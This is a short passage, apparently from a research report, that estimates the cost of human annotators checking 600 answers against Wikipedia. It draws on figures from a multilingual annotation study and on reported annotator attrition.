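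Checking 600 answers is manageable. In the multilingual study, 25 annotators each checked 100 short passages against a Wikipedia article at a total cost of $4,581, or about $1.80 per check. At that price, checking 600 answers twice would cost around $2,200, plus the cost of status labels and experts. Finding suitable annotators could be harder, since ul Islam and colleagues report that most of those who passed their screening test then left because the work took so much effort.
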